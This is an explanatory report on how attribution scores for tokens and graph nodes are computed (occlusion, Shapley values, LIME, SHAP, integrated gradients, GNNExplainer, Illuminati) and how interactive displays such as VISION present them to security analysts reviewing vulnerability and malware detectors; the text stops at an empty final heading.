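# Interactive attribution displays for security analysts: how they work and whether they help

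## What is an attribution, and what does a security analyst do with one?

Organisations defend their computers partly with machine-learning models, which learn from past examples to classify files, emails, source code or records of network traffic as, for example, malicious or harmless. A security analyst often reviews what the model flags and decides what to do. An attribution is intended to help the analyst by giving each part of a single input a score for how much it affected the model's output. An attribution display shows these scores on the input, usually as colour on text or on a graph. An interactive display also lets the user change the input, the view, the method or the selection and see the result.

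### The people who read model outputs

Many of these people work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes SOC analysts as working in tiers. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, sort incoming alerts. Tier 2 analysts investigate the harder cases, and the more experienced analysts at Tier 3 handle major incidents and look for threats on their own initiative. The sorting at Tier 1 is called triage, and it is the first decision on whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate an alert. The US government's catalogue of cybersecurity work lists part of this job as *Validate intrusion detection system alerts* (NICCS) and assigns it to staff in defensive cybersecurity and digital forensics.

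Triage is hard mainly because real attacks are so rare among the alerts. Analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Suppose 100,000 alerts arrive and ten are real. A model that catches all ten and wrongly flags just 1% of the rest still produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged alert in a hundred is a real attack. A false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time, but a missed attack may do far more harm, which is why *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats triage as a cost-sensitive decision.

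Malware reverse engineers have a slower job. *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2024) defines malware analysis as finding out whether a piece of software is malicious and what it can do. Analysts either examine the code without running it (static analysis) or observe it running in a controlled environment (dynamic analysis). For *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (2021), Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals at 18 companies about their goals. The most common goal was to extract the malicious behaviour, such as which files the program drops or which servers it contacts. Others wanted to group samples into families, write reports for clients or track attackers' techniques. Most of these people therefore need to know more than whether a sample is malicious.

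The third role is the reviewer, who decides whether a suspicious piece of code really contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. At curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, seven experienced maintainers do this work. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how they analyse the claim, question the reporter and try to reproduce the problem, which can take from a few hours to several days. AI has made such claims cheap to produce. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding potential flaws to working out which ones are real. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an estimate from the company Contrast Security that an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 to review at half an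 hour of an engineer's time each.

### What the model returns

The simplest output is a label, such as "spam" or "vulnerable". It usually comes with a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes as the probability that the label is correct. A confidence of 0.9 is accurate only if about nine in ten of the outputs with that number are right, and many models fall short of this. Some tools also rank their outputs by risk or severity, so that the analyst can start with the highest-ranked ones.

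All of these can be wrong in ways that the output alone does not reveal. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and judged three not to be bugs. The remaining claim was backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

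### A small worked example

Attributions are easiest to understand in a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For example, a hypothetical tool scores logins on four features and raises an alert when the score reaches 1.5.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed logins in the past hour | 12 | 0.2 | +2.4 |
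| Country new to this account (1 = yes) | 1 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Data uploaded, in hundreds of megabytes | 3 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
| Company-managed laptop (1 = yes) | 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| **Score** | | | **3.1** |

The right-hand column holds the attributions. Each is weight times value, and together they add up exactly to the score. An analyst can also use them to work out what would happen if one feature were different. With no failed logins, the score would drop to 0.7 and there would be no alert. A login from a familiar country would still score 1.6, which is enough to raise one. The managed laptop lowers the score, but not enough to prevent the alert. The table cannot show whether an attack took place, because an employee who forgot a password while travelling could produce the same four values.

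Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, is a real system of this kind. According to *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (2018), it computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where x lists the app's features, w lists their weights and b is a constant, and it labels the app malware when the score is zero or more. Each feature contributes its weight times its value, and these contributions add up to the score minus b. Drebin uses the same contributions to explain each prediction, according to *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (2022). For one malicious app, the most influential features were a connection to a suspicious web address and the use of text messages, both of which an analyst can check.

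Neural networks, which do much of this work today, have no single fixed weight for each feature because each feature's effect depends on the others. A separate method has to estimate how much each feature contributed to the output.

### Tokens and nodes

When the input is text or code, the parts that receive scores are usually tokens, the small units that a model reads, such as a word, a symbol or a piece of an identifier. A model might read the variable name `buffer_size` as three tokens. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows emails with tokens coloured red where they pushed the model towards "spam" and blue where they pushed it towards "legitimate", with the model's score printed above. In one example, the model let through a newsletter that was labelled as spam in the test data, and the blue words show what pushed the model towards "legitimate".

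Other models take a graph as input, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is one element, such as a code expression, a process or a file, and an edge is a relation between two nodes. Developers turn code into graphs because the order of its lines doesn't reliably show what a program does. One line may read a length from the network, and another, two hundred lines later, may copy that many bytes into a space too small for them. The danger comes from how the two lines are connected, and a graph can show that connection with edges for data flow (where a value travels), control flow (which step can follow which) and calls between functions.

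*Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) gives a second reason. Models that read tokens can pick up on variable names, function names or formatting, none of which makes code vulnerable. Some graph-based detectors therefore replace names with neutral ones such as VAR1. This removes one source of error, but graphs have irrelevant features too. For example, adding a line like `if (5 != 5) return;`, whose condition is never true, adds an edge to the graph without changing whether the code is vulnerable.

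System activity suits graphs for a similar reason. A word processor might start a command shell that downloads a file, which then runs. The log may record these steps thousands of lines apart, mixed with everything else the computer was doing, but in a graph of processes and files they are next to each other. Ndichu and colleagues count this kind of analysis among the main techniques for joining separate alerts into one account of an incident.

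### Three judgements

People use the same attribution display to answer different questions. A SOC analyst who has to close or escalate an alert needs to know whether this particular output is right. A reverse engineer or incident investigator wants to know what happened in this event or, for a piece of code, where the flaw is and how it works. A developer who builds or maintains the detector wants to know whether the model is sound, meaning that it will keep giving good outputs for good reasons on new inputs.

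An example in *UntrustVul* (2025) shows that these questions can have different answers. LineVul, a detector that reads code as tokens, correctly labelled a short function as vulnerable and gave each line a percentage for its influence on that label. The line containing the vulnerability received 8%, while line 5, on a different branch of the program, received 27%, and the line that only declares the function received 13%. A reviewer who followed the highest scores to find the flaw would have looked in the wrong place, and a developer would have had reason to suspect that the model was right by luck.

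Developers have good reason for that suspicion, because a model can learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the security property. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) found that a simple classifier scored well at detecting vulnerabilities when it was given only word counts, which don't show what the code does. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, show how attributions can expose a shortcut. They trained a model to recognise traffic from infected computers, and it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on harmless traffic) of 86.4%. The attributions showed that it relied heavily on the start time of each connection and on the source port, a number that the sending computer usually picks more or less arbitrarily. Start time is a clock reading, so all future traffic will have values the model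 never saw in training. An analyst with one alert to close could do little with this finding, but a developer should retrain the model.

Nadeem and colleagues call the two groups model users and model designers, and they observe that researchers often blur them. Of the 75 studies they classified, six assumed that the same person was both, and 17 named no intended reader. The same technique can serve either group. They point to two systems that highlight vulnerable code by the same general method, one to show users why the model flagged a snippet and the other to let designers check that the model relies on the right code. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) is explicitly aimed at designers. It uses line scores to show when a model relies on misleading cues, and does not address the needs of the human operator.

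In practice the division is not strict, since a malware analyst who keeps seeing absurd highlights will draw conclusions about the detector. But evidence that a display helps with one of the three judgements does not show that it helps with the other two.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and overreliance

An attribution can be good in two senses that people easily confuse. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how right it looks to a person. The distinction is standard in research on language models, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives it in nearly these terms. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct. Plausibility is much easier to assess, because researchers can ask people. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning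 directly, so researchers estimate faithfulness through indirect tests that rest on differing assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

An attribution can look sensible without reflecting what the model used, as Adebayo and colleagues showed in an experiment that Nadeem and colleagues recount. They reset a trained neural network's weights to random values, which erased everything it had learned. They then applied several attribution methods based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each part of the input. Some of these methods still produced highlights that followed patterns in the input. A viewer who saw a sensible-looking region highlighted would have taken it for the model's reason, even though the model had retained nothing from its training. Reviewers can make the same mistake with code.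 Calls that copy memory are a well-known source of vulnerabilities in C, so a red mark on one looks right to any experienced reviewer, whether or not the model relied on it.

An attribution can also look absurd to an analyst and still describe the model accurately. The high score on start time in the traffic detector is an example, because the model did rely heavily on that feature.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned. The corresponding risk in a SOC is overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Analysts can over-rely on a tool even without highlights. Ndichu and colleagues list relying too heavily on a tool's severity scores among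 the habits that analysts adopt under a constant stream of poor alerts. Experiments with people are needed to determine whether a convincing highlight makes the habit worse, or a faithful one weakens it.

### The person in the loop

Writers on security tools often promise a "human in the loop". In this report, the phrase means that a person makes the decision or can overturn it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) draws a finer distinction: a person in the loop approves each action before the machine carries it out, while a person on the loop lets the machine act within set limits and can veto or halt it. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) makes a similar distinction for SOCs and warns that full human control of every step slows the work down.

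European law has comparable wording for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which may not include every security detector. The European Commission's *Article 14* page on the AI Act gives the general duty to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The detailed text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that overseers should remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on an output and should be able to disregard, override or reverse that output.

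Being able to overturn a decision is of little use to an analyst who never looks at it. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey that found 55% of alerts are never investigated, though Dropzone AI, which conducted the survey, has a commercial interest in the result. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a person who approves actions needs competence in the task, the relevant information and enough time to decide. An attribution display can add to the information, but reading it takes some of that time.

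## How are scores for tokens and graph nodes calculated?

Calculating the scores also takes time. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), Warnecke, Arp and colleagues timed six methods on four security models and found that they took from microseconds to minutes per input. Unlike the login example, a neural network has no fixed weights that give the scores directly. A method has to run the network on altered versions of the input, or use gradients to measure how small changes to the input affect the output, and then turn the results into one score per token or node.

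Any such method must define what it means for a part to be absent. A code model cannot take a gap as input, so the tool might delete the token, replace it with a neutral one, or set to zero the numbers that represent it inside the model. In their tests, Warnecke and colleagues set tokens of C code to zero, but replaced instructions in Android apps with one that does nothing. The choice can change the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

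### Occlusion

The simplest method is occlusion, which removes one part and measures the change in the output:

score of A = f(whole input) − f(input without A)

Here f is the model's output, for example the probability that a function is vulnerable. Occlusion requires only a replacement for the missing token and the ability to run the model. An input of n tokens takes n + 1 runs, so a snippet of 50 tokens takes 51.

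Two small examples show where it goes wrong. In each, only two tokens in a function, A and B, affect the model's output. In the first, A sets the size of a small buffer and B sets the length of a large copy into it, and the output rises only when both are present. In the second, A and B are separate calls to `gets`, a C function that reads input without limiting its length, and either call alone is enough to raise the output.

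| Tokens present | Output when both are necessary | Output when either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When both tokens are necessary, removing either one lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2, so each scores 0.7. The two scores add up to 1.4, although the tokens together raise the output by only 0.8. When either token is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, so both score 0.

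A display of the second result would be blank, even though either call alone would be enough to produce the alert. A score of 0 means only that removing that one token, with everything else in place, makes no difference. An analyst could easily take the blank display to mean that the model had no reason for its output and dismiss a correct alert, or could decide that the two calls are harmless. If the analyst could remove both calls at once, the output would fall to 0.1 and the cause would be obvious. Such cases are likely to be common in security, since careless code often repeats the same mistake and malware often contains several suspicious elements.

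### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid the blank screen by testing each token in more than one context. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the method starts from an empty input, adds the tokens one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each token's credits.

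Two tokens can be added in only two orders. When both are necessary, adding A raises the output by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 if A comes first and by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 if it comes second, so A's score is the average, 0.4. When either token is enough alone, adding A raises the output by 0.8 if A comes first and by 0 if it comes second, which also averages to 0.4. B gets the same scores as A, so in both cases the two scores add up to 0.8, the amount by which the two tokens together raised the output.

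The general formula for token i among n tokens is:

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other tokens, and s is the number of tokens in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all token orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. The second is the change from adding i to S. Occlusion uses only the set that contains all the other tokens.

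Unlike occlusion, however, Shapley values do not show the analyst whether fixing one line would be enough. Each token scores 0.4 in both functions, but fixing one line would lower the output to 0.2 in the first function and leave it at 0.9 in the second. A separate calculation, f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none), distinguishes the two cases. It gives 0.6 when both tokens are necessary and −0.8 when either suffices. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, an extension of Shapley values that gives scores of this kind to groups of features. A display with one colour per token has no obvious place to show these interaction scores.

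The larger obstacle is computing time. The number of sets doubles with each added token, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. A snippet of 50 tokens has about 1.1 quadrillion sets, which would take more than 35,000 years at a thousandth of a second per run.

### LIME and SHAP

Two widely used methods make do with a sample of the possible sets. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates the model near one input with a linear model like the login example. It makes many copies of the input with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from the words that are present:

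g(z) = c + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the fitted coefficients φ are the scores. The fit minimises the squared difference between g and the real model, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many words can receive a score, so that a person can take in the result.

The scores can change considerably depending on how much more weight the fit gives to copies similar to the original. If all four versions in the two-token examples count equally, each token scores 0.4 in both functions, the same as its Shapley value. If the weights are instead 1 for the complete version, 0.5 for each one-token version and 0.1 for the empty version, each token scores 0.58 when both are necessary and 0.16 when either suffices. The more the weight shifts towards the complete version and its nearest neighbours,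 the closer these scores come to the occlusion scores of 0.7 and 0. A user who doesn't know the weighting cannot tell whether the displayed scores are closer to Shapley values or to occlusion scores.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that one particular choice of weights makes the linear fit return exactly the Shapley values. They gave the name SHAP to their general approach and Kernel SHAP to this version of it. A copy that keeps k of the n tokens has the weight:

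(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. Copies with almost all or almost none of the tokens present get the most weight, because they show the effect of a single token most clearly. The scores are exact only if the fit includes every possible copy, so in practice Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample. For models built from decision trees, which are common in malware detection, a variant called TreeSHAP can use the trees' structure to calculate exact scores quickly.

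Even exact SHAP values depend on the rule for handling absent features. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) examines two common rules for detectors that read measurements of Windows program files. One fills in the missing measurements from other files, which creates combinations that no real program would have. The other estimates them from the measurements that are present, which keeps the combinations realistic but can give nonzero scores to features that the model doesn't use.

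Suppose a detector uses one measure of how random a file's bytes look, and two other columns in the data carry the same information. Whichever of the three is added first gets all the credit, because the other two then add no information. Each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit, even though the detector uses only one of them. Mohseni and colleagues added such redundant columns to a malware dataset while leaving two detectors unchanged. Credit shifted away from the features the detectors used, closely matching this calculation, and the detectors performed as well as before.

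LIME and SHAP can also leave the display blank. Warnecke and colleagues found that both need some of the altered copies to receive the opposite label, because otherwise the linear model has no difference in labels to fit. They tested this on a neural network that uses the same kind of app features as Drebin. At least 5% of the copies switched to "malicious" for only 31% of the harmless apps, and SHAP returned all zeros for one harmless app. Removing features from a malicious app often makes it look harmless, but removing them from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. An analyst may therefore get no explanation of why the model let an app through.

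### Integrated gradients

If the analyst's tool has full access to the network, it can use gradients, but a single gradient can mislead when the model is already confident. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but at x = 1 the curve is almost flat, so the gradient is only 0.034 and makes x look unimportant.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this problem by adding up gradients along the whole way to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and moves in a straight line to the real input x:

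φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The fraction α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. At each point, the method takes the gradient for part i, then multiplies the average of these gradients by the distance part i has moved from the baseline. In the example above, this gives x the full 0.993.

The model converts each code token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can change gradually even though the token itself can't. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all zeros for text. The tool calculates a score for each number in the embedding and adds these up to get the token's score. It approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, each of which requires running the model and computing a gradient. The scores should add up to the difference between the model's output at the real input and at the baseline. If they don't,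 the tool should use more steps.

Integrated gradients also uses the model's output for half-strength tokens, which never occur in real code, so the four outputs in the two-token table are not enough to calculate it. If the baseline stands for the version with neither token, those outputs guarantee only that the two scores add up to 0.8. How the credit is divided between the tokens also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature receives half the credit, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the second receives all of it. Both answers are correct, because the second compares the input with a version that already contains the first feature.

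### What the methods cost during triage

The table compares what each method needs and how many times it has to run the model on a snippet of 50 tokens.

| Method | What it needs | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs, a replacement for missing tokens | 51 |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs, a rule for missing tokens | About 1.1 quadrillion |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs, a rule for missing tokens | As many as the user chooses to sample |
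| LIME | Outputs, a replacement, a measure of similarity | Typically hundreds or thousands |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients, a baseline | Typically 20 to 300, each with a gradient |

Warnecke and colleagues timed three of these methods on VulDeePecker, a small neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in snippets of 50 tokens. On an ordinary server processor, LIME took 0.03 seconds per snippet, integrated gradients 0.4 seconds and SHAP 5 seconds. The figures for LIME and SHAP exclude the time spent making the altered copies and running the model on them, so the true times are longer.

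An analyst who opens one alert to see why it is there can tolerate a five-second wait. At that rate, preparing SHAP scores in advance for 10,000 alerts would take about 14 hours, compared with a little over an hour for integrated gradients. Scores take longer to calculate for larger models because the methods run the model many times. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain an output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, but about ten minutes for a large image network. A display that recalculates the scores whenever the user edits the code makes the user wait each time.

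### Scores for graphs

A graph neural network begins with a list of attributes for each node, such as the keywords in a line of code. In each layer, every node receives messages from its neighbours along the edges and combines them with its own information. After several layers, the network merges all the nodes into one output for the whole graph. A node's contribution therefore depends on both its attributes and its connections. As with tokens, testing every combination of edges is infeasible because each extra edge doubles the number of combinations.

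GNNExplainer, an early method for these networks, learns which edges matter instead of testing combinations. He, Ji and Huang (2023), in *ILLUMINATI*, describe how it works. The method attaches an adjustable number to each edge, converts it to a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplies the messages along that edge by the weight. This set of weights is a mask. A second mask does the same for the attributes. The method runs the masked graph through the network and calculates:

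loss = −log P(original label | masked graph)

The loss is small when the network still gives the original label with high probability. The method uses gradients to adjust the masks many times, reducing the loss while the network stays fixed. It then presents the edges with high weights as important.

GNNExplainer has two weaknesses for security work. It gives an attribute the same weight in every node, and it identifies important nodes only through their edges. He et al. illustrate the second weakness with a "double free", a flaw in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice, in this case on lines 9 and 12. GNNExplainer highlighted two edges leading to line 9 but none at line 12, so the second release was missing from the explanation. An analyst would have seen only one release, which is normal and harmless.

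He and colleagues designed Illuminati to correct this. It learns masks in a similar way, but each attribute of each node has its own weight. It then calculates the node scores in three steps:

1. It combines the weights of a node's attributes into one attribute score, using their geometric mean, or learns a single weight for all of them.
2. It scores each message by multiplying the weight of the edge by the attribute score of the node that sends it.
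3. It combines the scores of the node's outgoing messages, does the same for the incoming ones, and merges the two results. The combining rule can vary, and one option is to take the maximum each time.

For example, if a node has an attribute score of 0.8 and two outgoing edges with weights of 0.9 and 0.2, its outgoing messages score 0.72 and 0.16. If its only incoming message scores 0.30, the maximum rule gives the node 0.72. A simpler formula that He and colleagues also considered takes the geometric mean of the outgoing edges. It would have given this node only 0.34, because the unimportant edge would have lowered the average.

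Illuminati also pushes many of the mask weights to exactly 0 or 1 during learning, because a real edge either exists or doesn't, and a graph full of partial edges may affect the network in ways that no real graph would. It keeps the continuous values for the final scores.

Unlike Shapley values, these scores do not add up to the model's output, so a score of 0.72 does not mean a node contributed twice as much as one with 0.36. They are also never negative, so to see which nodes support "harmless" when the model's label is "vulnerable", the tool has to learn a new set of masks with "harmless" as the target.

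### Models that analysts can reach only through a programming interface

Many organisations use a detector that runs on the supplier's computers. Their software sends it a file or a piece of code through a programming interface (API) and receives a label, perhaps with a confidence score. Integrated gradients will not work with such a model unless the supplier adds it to the service, because calculating gradients requires the network's internal parameters. Warnecke and colleagues call methods that need these parameters white-box methods. Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP are black-box methods, which need only the model's outputs, so a customer or an outside auditor can use them.

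GNNExplainer and Illuminati need access to the model's internals because they put weights on the edges inside the network and use gradients to improve them. They can't do this through an API that accepts source code and returns a label. According to He and colleagues, the two methods require no prior knowledge of the model, which is true in the sense that the user need not know how the network is built. PGM-Explainer, another method in their comparison, changes node attributes at random and records how the output responds, so it can work from outputs alone if the API accepts graphs. It took about three times as long as Illuminati on the double-free examples.

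Black-box methods also work less well when the API returns little information. If removing a token lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.60, occlusion can measure the drop. If the API returns only the label "vulnerable" both times, the token scores 0, and much of the display may be blank just because the API omits the confidence. Each altered copy also needs a separate request, which may cost money, count towards a usage limit or send confidential code to the supplier again.

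Alternatively, the analyst's organisation can collect many of the remote model's outputs, train a substitute network to imitate them, and apply a white-box method to the substitute. Warnecke and colleagues tried this with two malware detectors. The substitutes' explanations shared about seven of their ten most important features with the original model's explanations for Android apps, but only five or six for PDF files.

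## How does an interactive display for vulnerable code work?

Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025), in *VISION*, avoided the problem of limited access by training their own detector for vulnerable C functions. They could then apply Illuminati directly to the network and show the resulting node scores on both the source code and a graph. Their system, also called VISION, is a useful case because they describe every step from raw code to coloured screen. The master's thesis behind the project, Egea Hernández's *Improving Robustness in Vulnerability Detection via Counterfactual Augmentation* (2025), describes the interface in more detail.

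VISION checks code for one kind of flaw, improper input validation, which is number 20 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. A typical case is a function that rejects screen numbers that are too high but accepts negative ones.

### From source code to a graph

One function that appears throughout both accounts is `param_get_mode`, from a Linux security module called AppArmor. It writes the name of the module's current mode into a buffer. It first checks that the caller has administrator rights and, if not, returns the error code EPERM ("operation not permitted"). It then checks that AppArmor is switched on. The safe version ends with these two lines:

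```c
int mode = aa_g_profile_mode;
return sprintf(buffer, "%s", profile_mode_names[mode]);
```

Here `profile_mode_names` is a list of names, and `mode`, which comes from the module's own settings, is the position to look up. In the vulnerable version, the caller supplies `mode` and the function doesn't check it. A number beyond the end of the list makes the program read memory it shouldn't.

VISION passes the function to Joern, a tool that analyses code without running it. Joern builds a code property graph, which combines three graphs of the same code:

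- The abstract syntax tree shows how the code is nested. The expression `profile_mode_names[mode]` is one node, with `profile_mode_names` and `mode` as separate nodes below it.
- In the control flow graph, one edge leads from the permission check to the EPERM error, and another leads to the AppArmor check.
- In the data flow graph of the vulnerable version, an edge leads from the parameter `mode` to the lookup.

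Each graph alone misses many flaws. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which researchers wrote search patterns for these graphs by hand. Patterns that used only syntax trees found only insecure arguments. Adding control flow also revealed resource leaks and some uses of memory after its release. With data flow as well, the patterns could describe most types of vulnerability, but not race conditions, which depend on timing at run time, or design errors, which depend on what the developers intended.

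According to Egea Hernández, the only edges VISION's network received in the experiments were those from the syntax tree. But the display also lets the user switch to the control flow graph or the full code property graph. An analyst who sees two red nodes joined by a data flow edge could reasonably think the network used that edge, although it never received it.

### From the graph to a prediction

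The network follows the design of Devign, Zhou and colleagues' detector. Each node starts with a list of numbers that represents its code and type, such as a variable or a function call. To get the numbers for the code, VISION removes comments, literals and special characters, then averages learned vectors for the node's remaining tokens.

In each round of messages between neighbours, the network updates node j as follows:

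hⱼ(t) = GRU(hⱼ(t − 1), mⱼ(t))

Here hⱼ(t) is the node's list of numbers after round t, and mⱼ(t) is the sum of the messages from its neighbours. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a small network that learns how much old information to keep and how much new information to add. VISION uses six rounds, so information can travel up to six edges. The numbers for `mode` can therefore include information from the lookup that uses it.

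The network's output stage has two branches, one that processes the final node lists and one that processes the final and starting lists together. The network multiplies their results and converts the product into a number between 0 and 1, which the display shows as the confidence.

This confidence is not a reliable probability. The training code printed in the thesis converts the output to a number between 0 and 1, then passes it to a loss function that converts it again, so the output that minimises the loss differs from the proportion of similar functions that are vulnerable. If 60% of them are vulnerable, the best output is about 0.41, and if 75% are, it is 1.

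Graph networks are also no longer the strongest detectors. *Data and Context Matter* reports that newer transformers, the type of network behind large language models, outperformed them by a wide margin after training on large amounts of code. Transformers take tokens as input, so a display for a transformer could still colour the source code, but it would need a different attribution method and would have no scored graph.

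### What appears on the screen

The user loads a function from the dataset, at random or by its ID, and submits it. VISION runs the network, calculates the node scores with Illuminati, and shows the predicted label and confidence above three tabs.

The first tab shows the source code and colours each token by its score, using warmer colours for higher scores. The second tab shows the graph on the same colour scale, so a user who notices a red token can find the matching node and see what it connects to. A histogram shows whether the high scores are concentrated in a few nodes or spread across many. The third tab shows smaller graphs that contain only selected nodes.

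For the safe version of `param_get_mode`, the network correctly predicted "benign", the dataset's word for code without the vulnerability. The strongest colours fell on the permission check, the AppArmor check and the last line. Neither check validates `mode`, and both also appear in the vulnerable version, so they can't explain why only one version is safe. The highlights still look plausible because security code should contain checks, and Egea Hernández takes them as a sign that the network has learned to recognise validation.

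The colours also change meaning with the prediction, because Illuminati scores only the support for the label the network gave. A red line is a reason for concern when the network predicts "vulnerable", but a reason to think the code is safe when it predicts "benign". An analyst used to red as a warning could easily misread the second case.

The user can change the selection and the view in the display, but the thesis describes no way to enter new code or edit a function. So a user who suspects that the network relies on the permission check cannot delete the check and rerun the network.

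### Positive, negative and optimal subgraphs

The smaller graphs are supposed to show which nodes are enough for the prediction and which nodes it depends on. Egea Hernández illustrates them with a function that copies a user's input into a 100-character buffer. The function checks that there is an input, but not that it fits. The copying line has a score of 0.92, the function header 0.85, the check 0.74 and the buffer declaration 0.32. Two lines that print messages score 0.10 or less.

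| Graph | Lines it contains | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | All | 0.98 |
| Positive subgraph | Header, copy | 0.87 |
| Negative subgraph | Header, check, copy | 0.92 |
| Optimal subgraph | Header, buffer, check, copy | 0.95 |

VISION builds the positive subgraph by adding nodes in order of score, highest first, until the network gives the correct label. Here two lines are enough, but they don't include the buffer declaration, and a reviewer needs the buffer's length to see why the copy is dangerous. A subgraph that is sufficient for the network may therefore be too small to explain the flaw to a person.

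The negative subgraph is meant to show what the prediction depends on, but the thesis defines it in two ways. In the first definition, VISION removes the least important nodes first until the label changes. In the second, the subgraph is the smallest set of nodes whose removal changes the label. Only the second fits the example. Removing the least important nodes first would leave the header, the check and the copy, and then just the header and the copy, which still give a confidence of 0.87, so the label would not yet have changed.

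Egea and colleagues also define the optimal subgraph differently from the thesis. They define it as the set of nodes with the highest confidence, while the thesis describes a balance between confidence and size. In the example, the full graph has the highest confidence, so only the thesis's definition gives the set in the table. These differences matter to a user who wants to know what would happen if a highlighted line were different.

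### Comparing a function with its counterfactual

Each function in the dataset has a counterfactual, a slightly edited version with the opposite label. The user can switch between the two with tabs and compare the predictions and colours. For `param_get_mode`, the important edit makes the caller supply `mode`. A sound detector should change its prediction, and the scores should shift towards the parameter and the lookup. If the prediction changes but the colours stay on the permission check, the user has reason to doubt either the detector or the scores.

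Egea and colleagues created these pairs mainly to train a better detector. They started with 14,944 functions from PrimeVul, a collection of real code. Only 471 of the functions were vulnerable. They used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to add a vulnerability to each benign function and remove the one in each vulnerable function. Discarding the failed edits left 13,778 pairs. The two functions in a pair share almost all their code, so a network that relies on the shared parts will misclassify one of them.

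This works only if the edits change whether the code is vulnerable. Software checked the syntax and removed duplicates, but Egea Hernández reports that people reviewed only 50 of the nearly 15,000 edited functions. The labels can be uncertain. In one published example, the benign function passes an empty value to another function, `net_cmd`, and the edited one passes a number from the caller together with its correct size. Whether that is dangerous depends on what `net_cmd` does with the number, and neither version contains that code.

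### The node score dependency matrix

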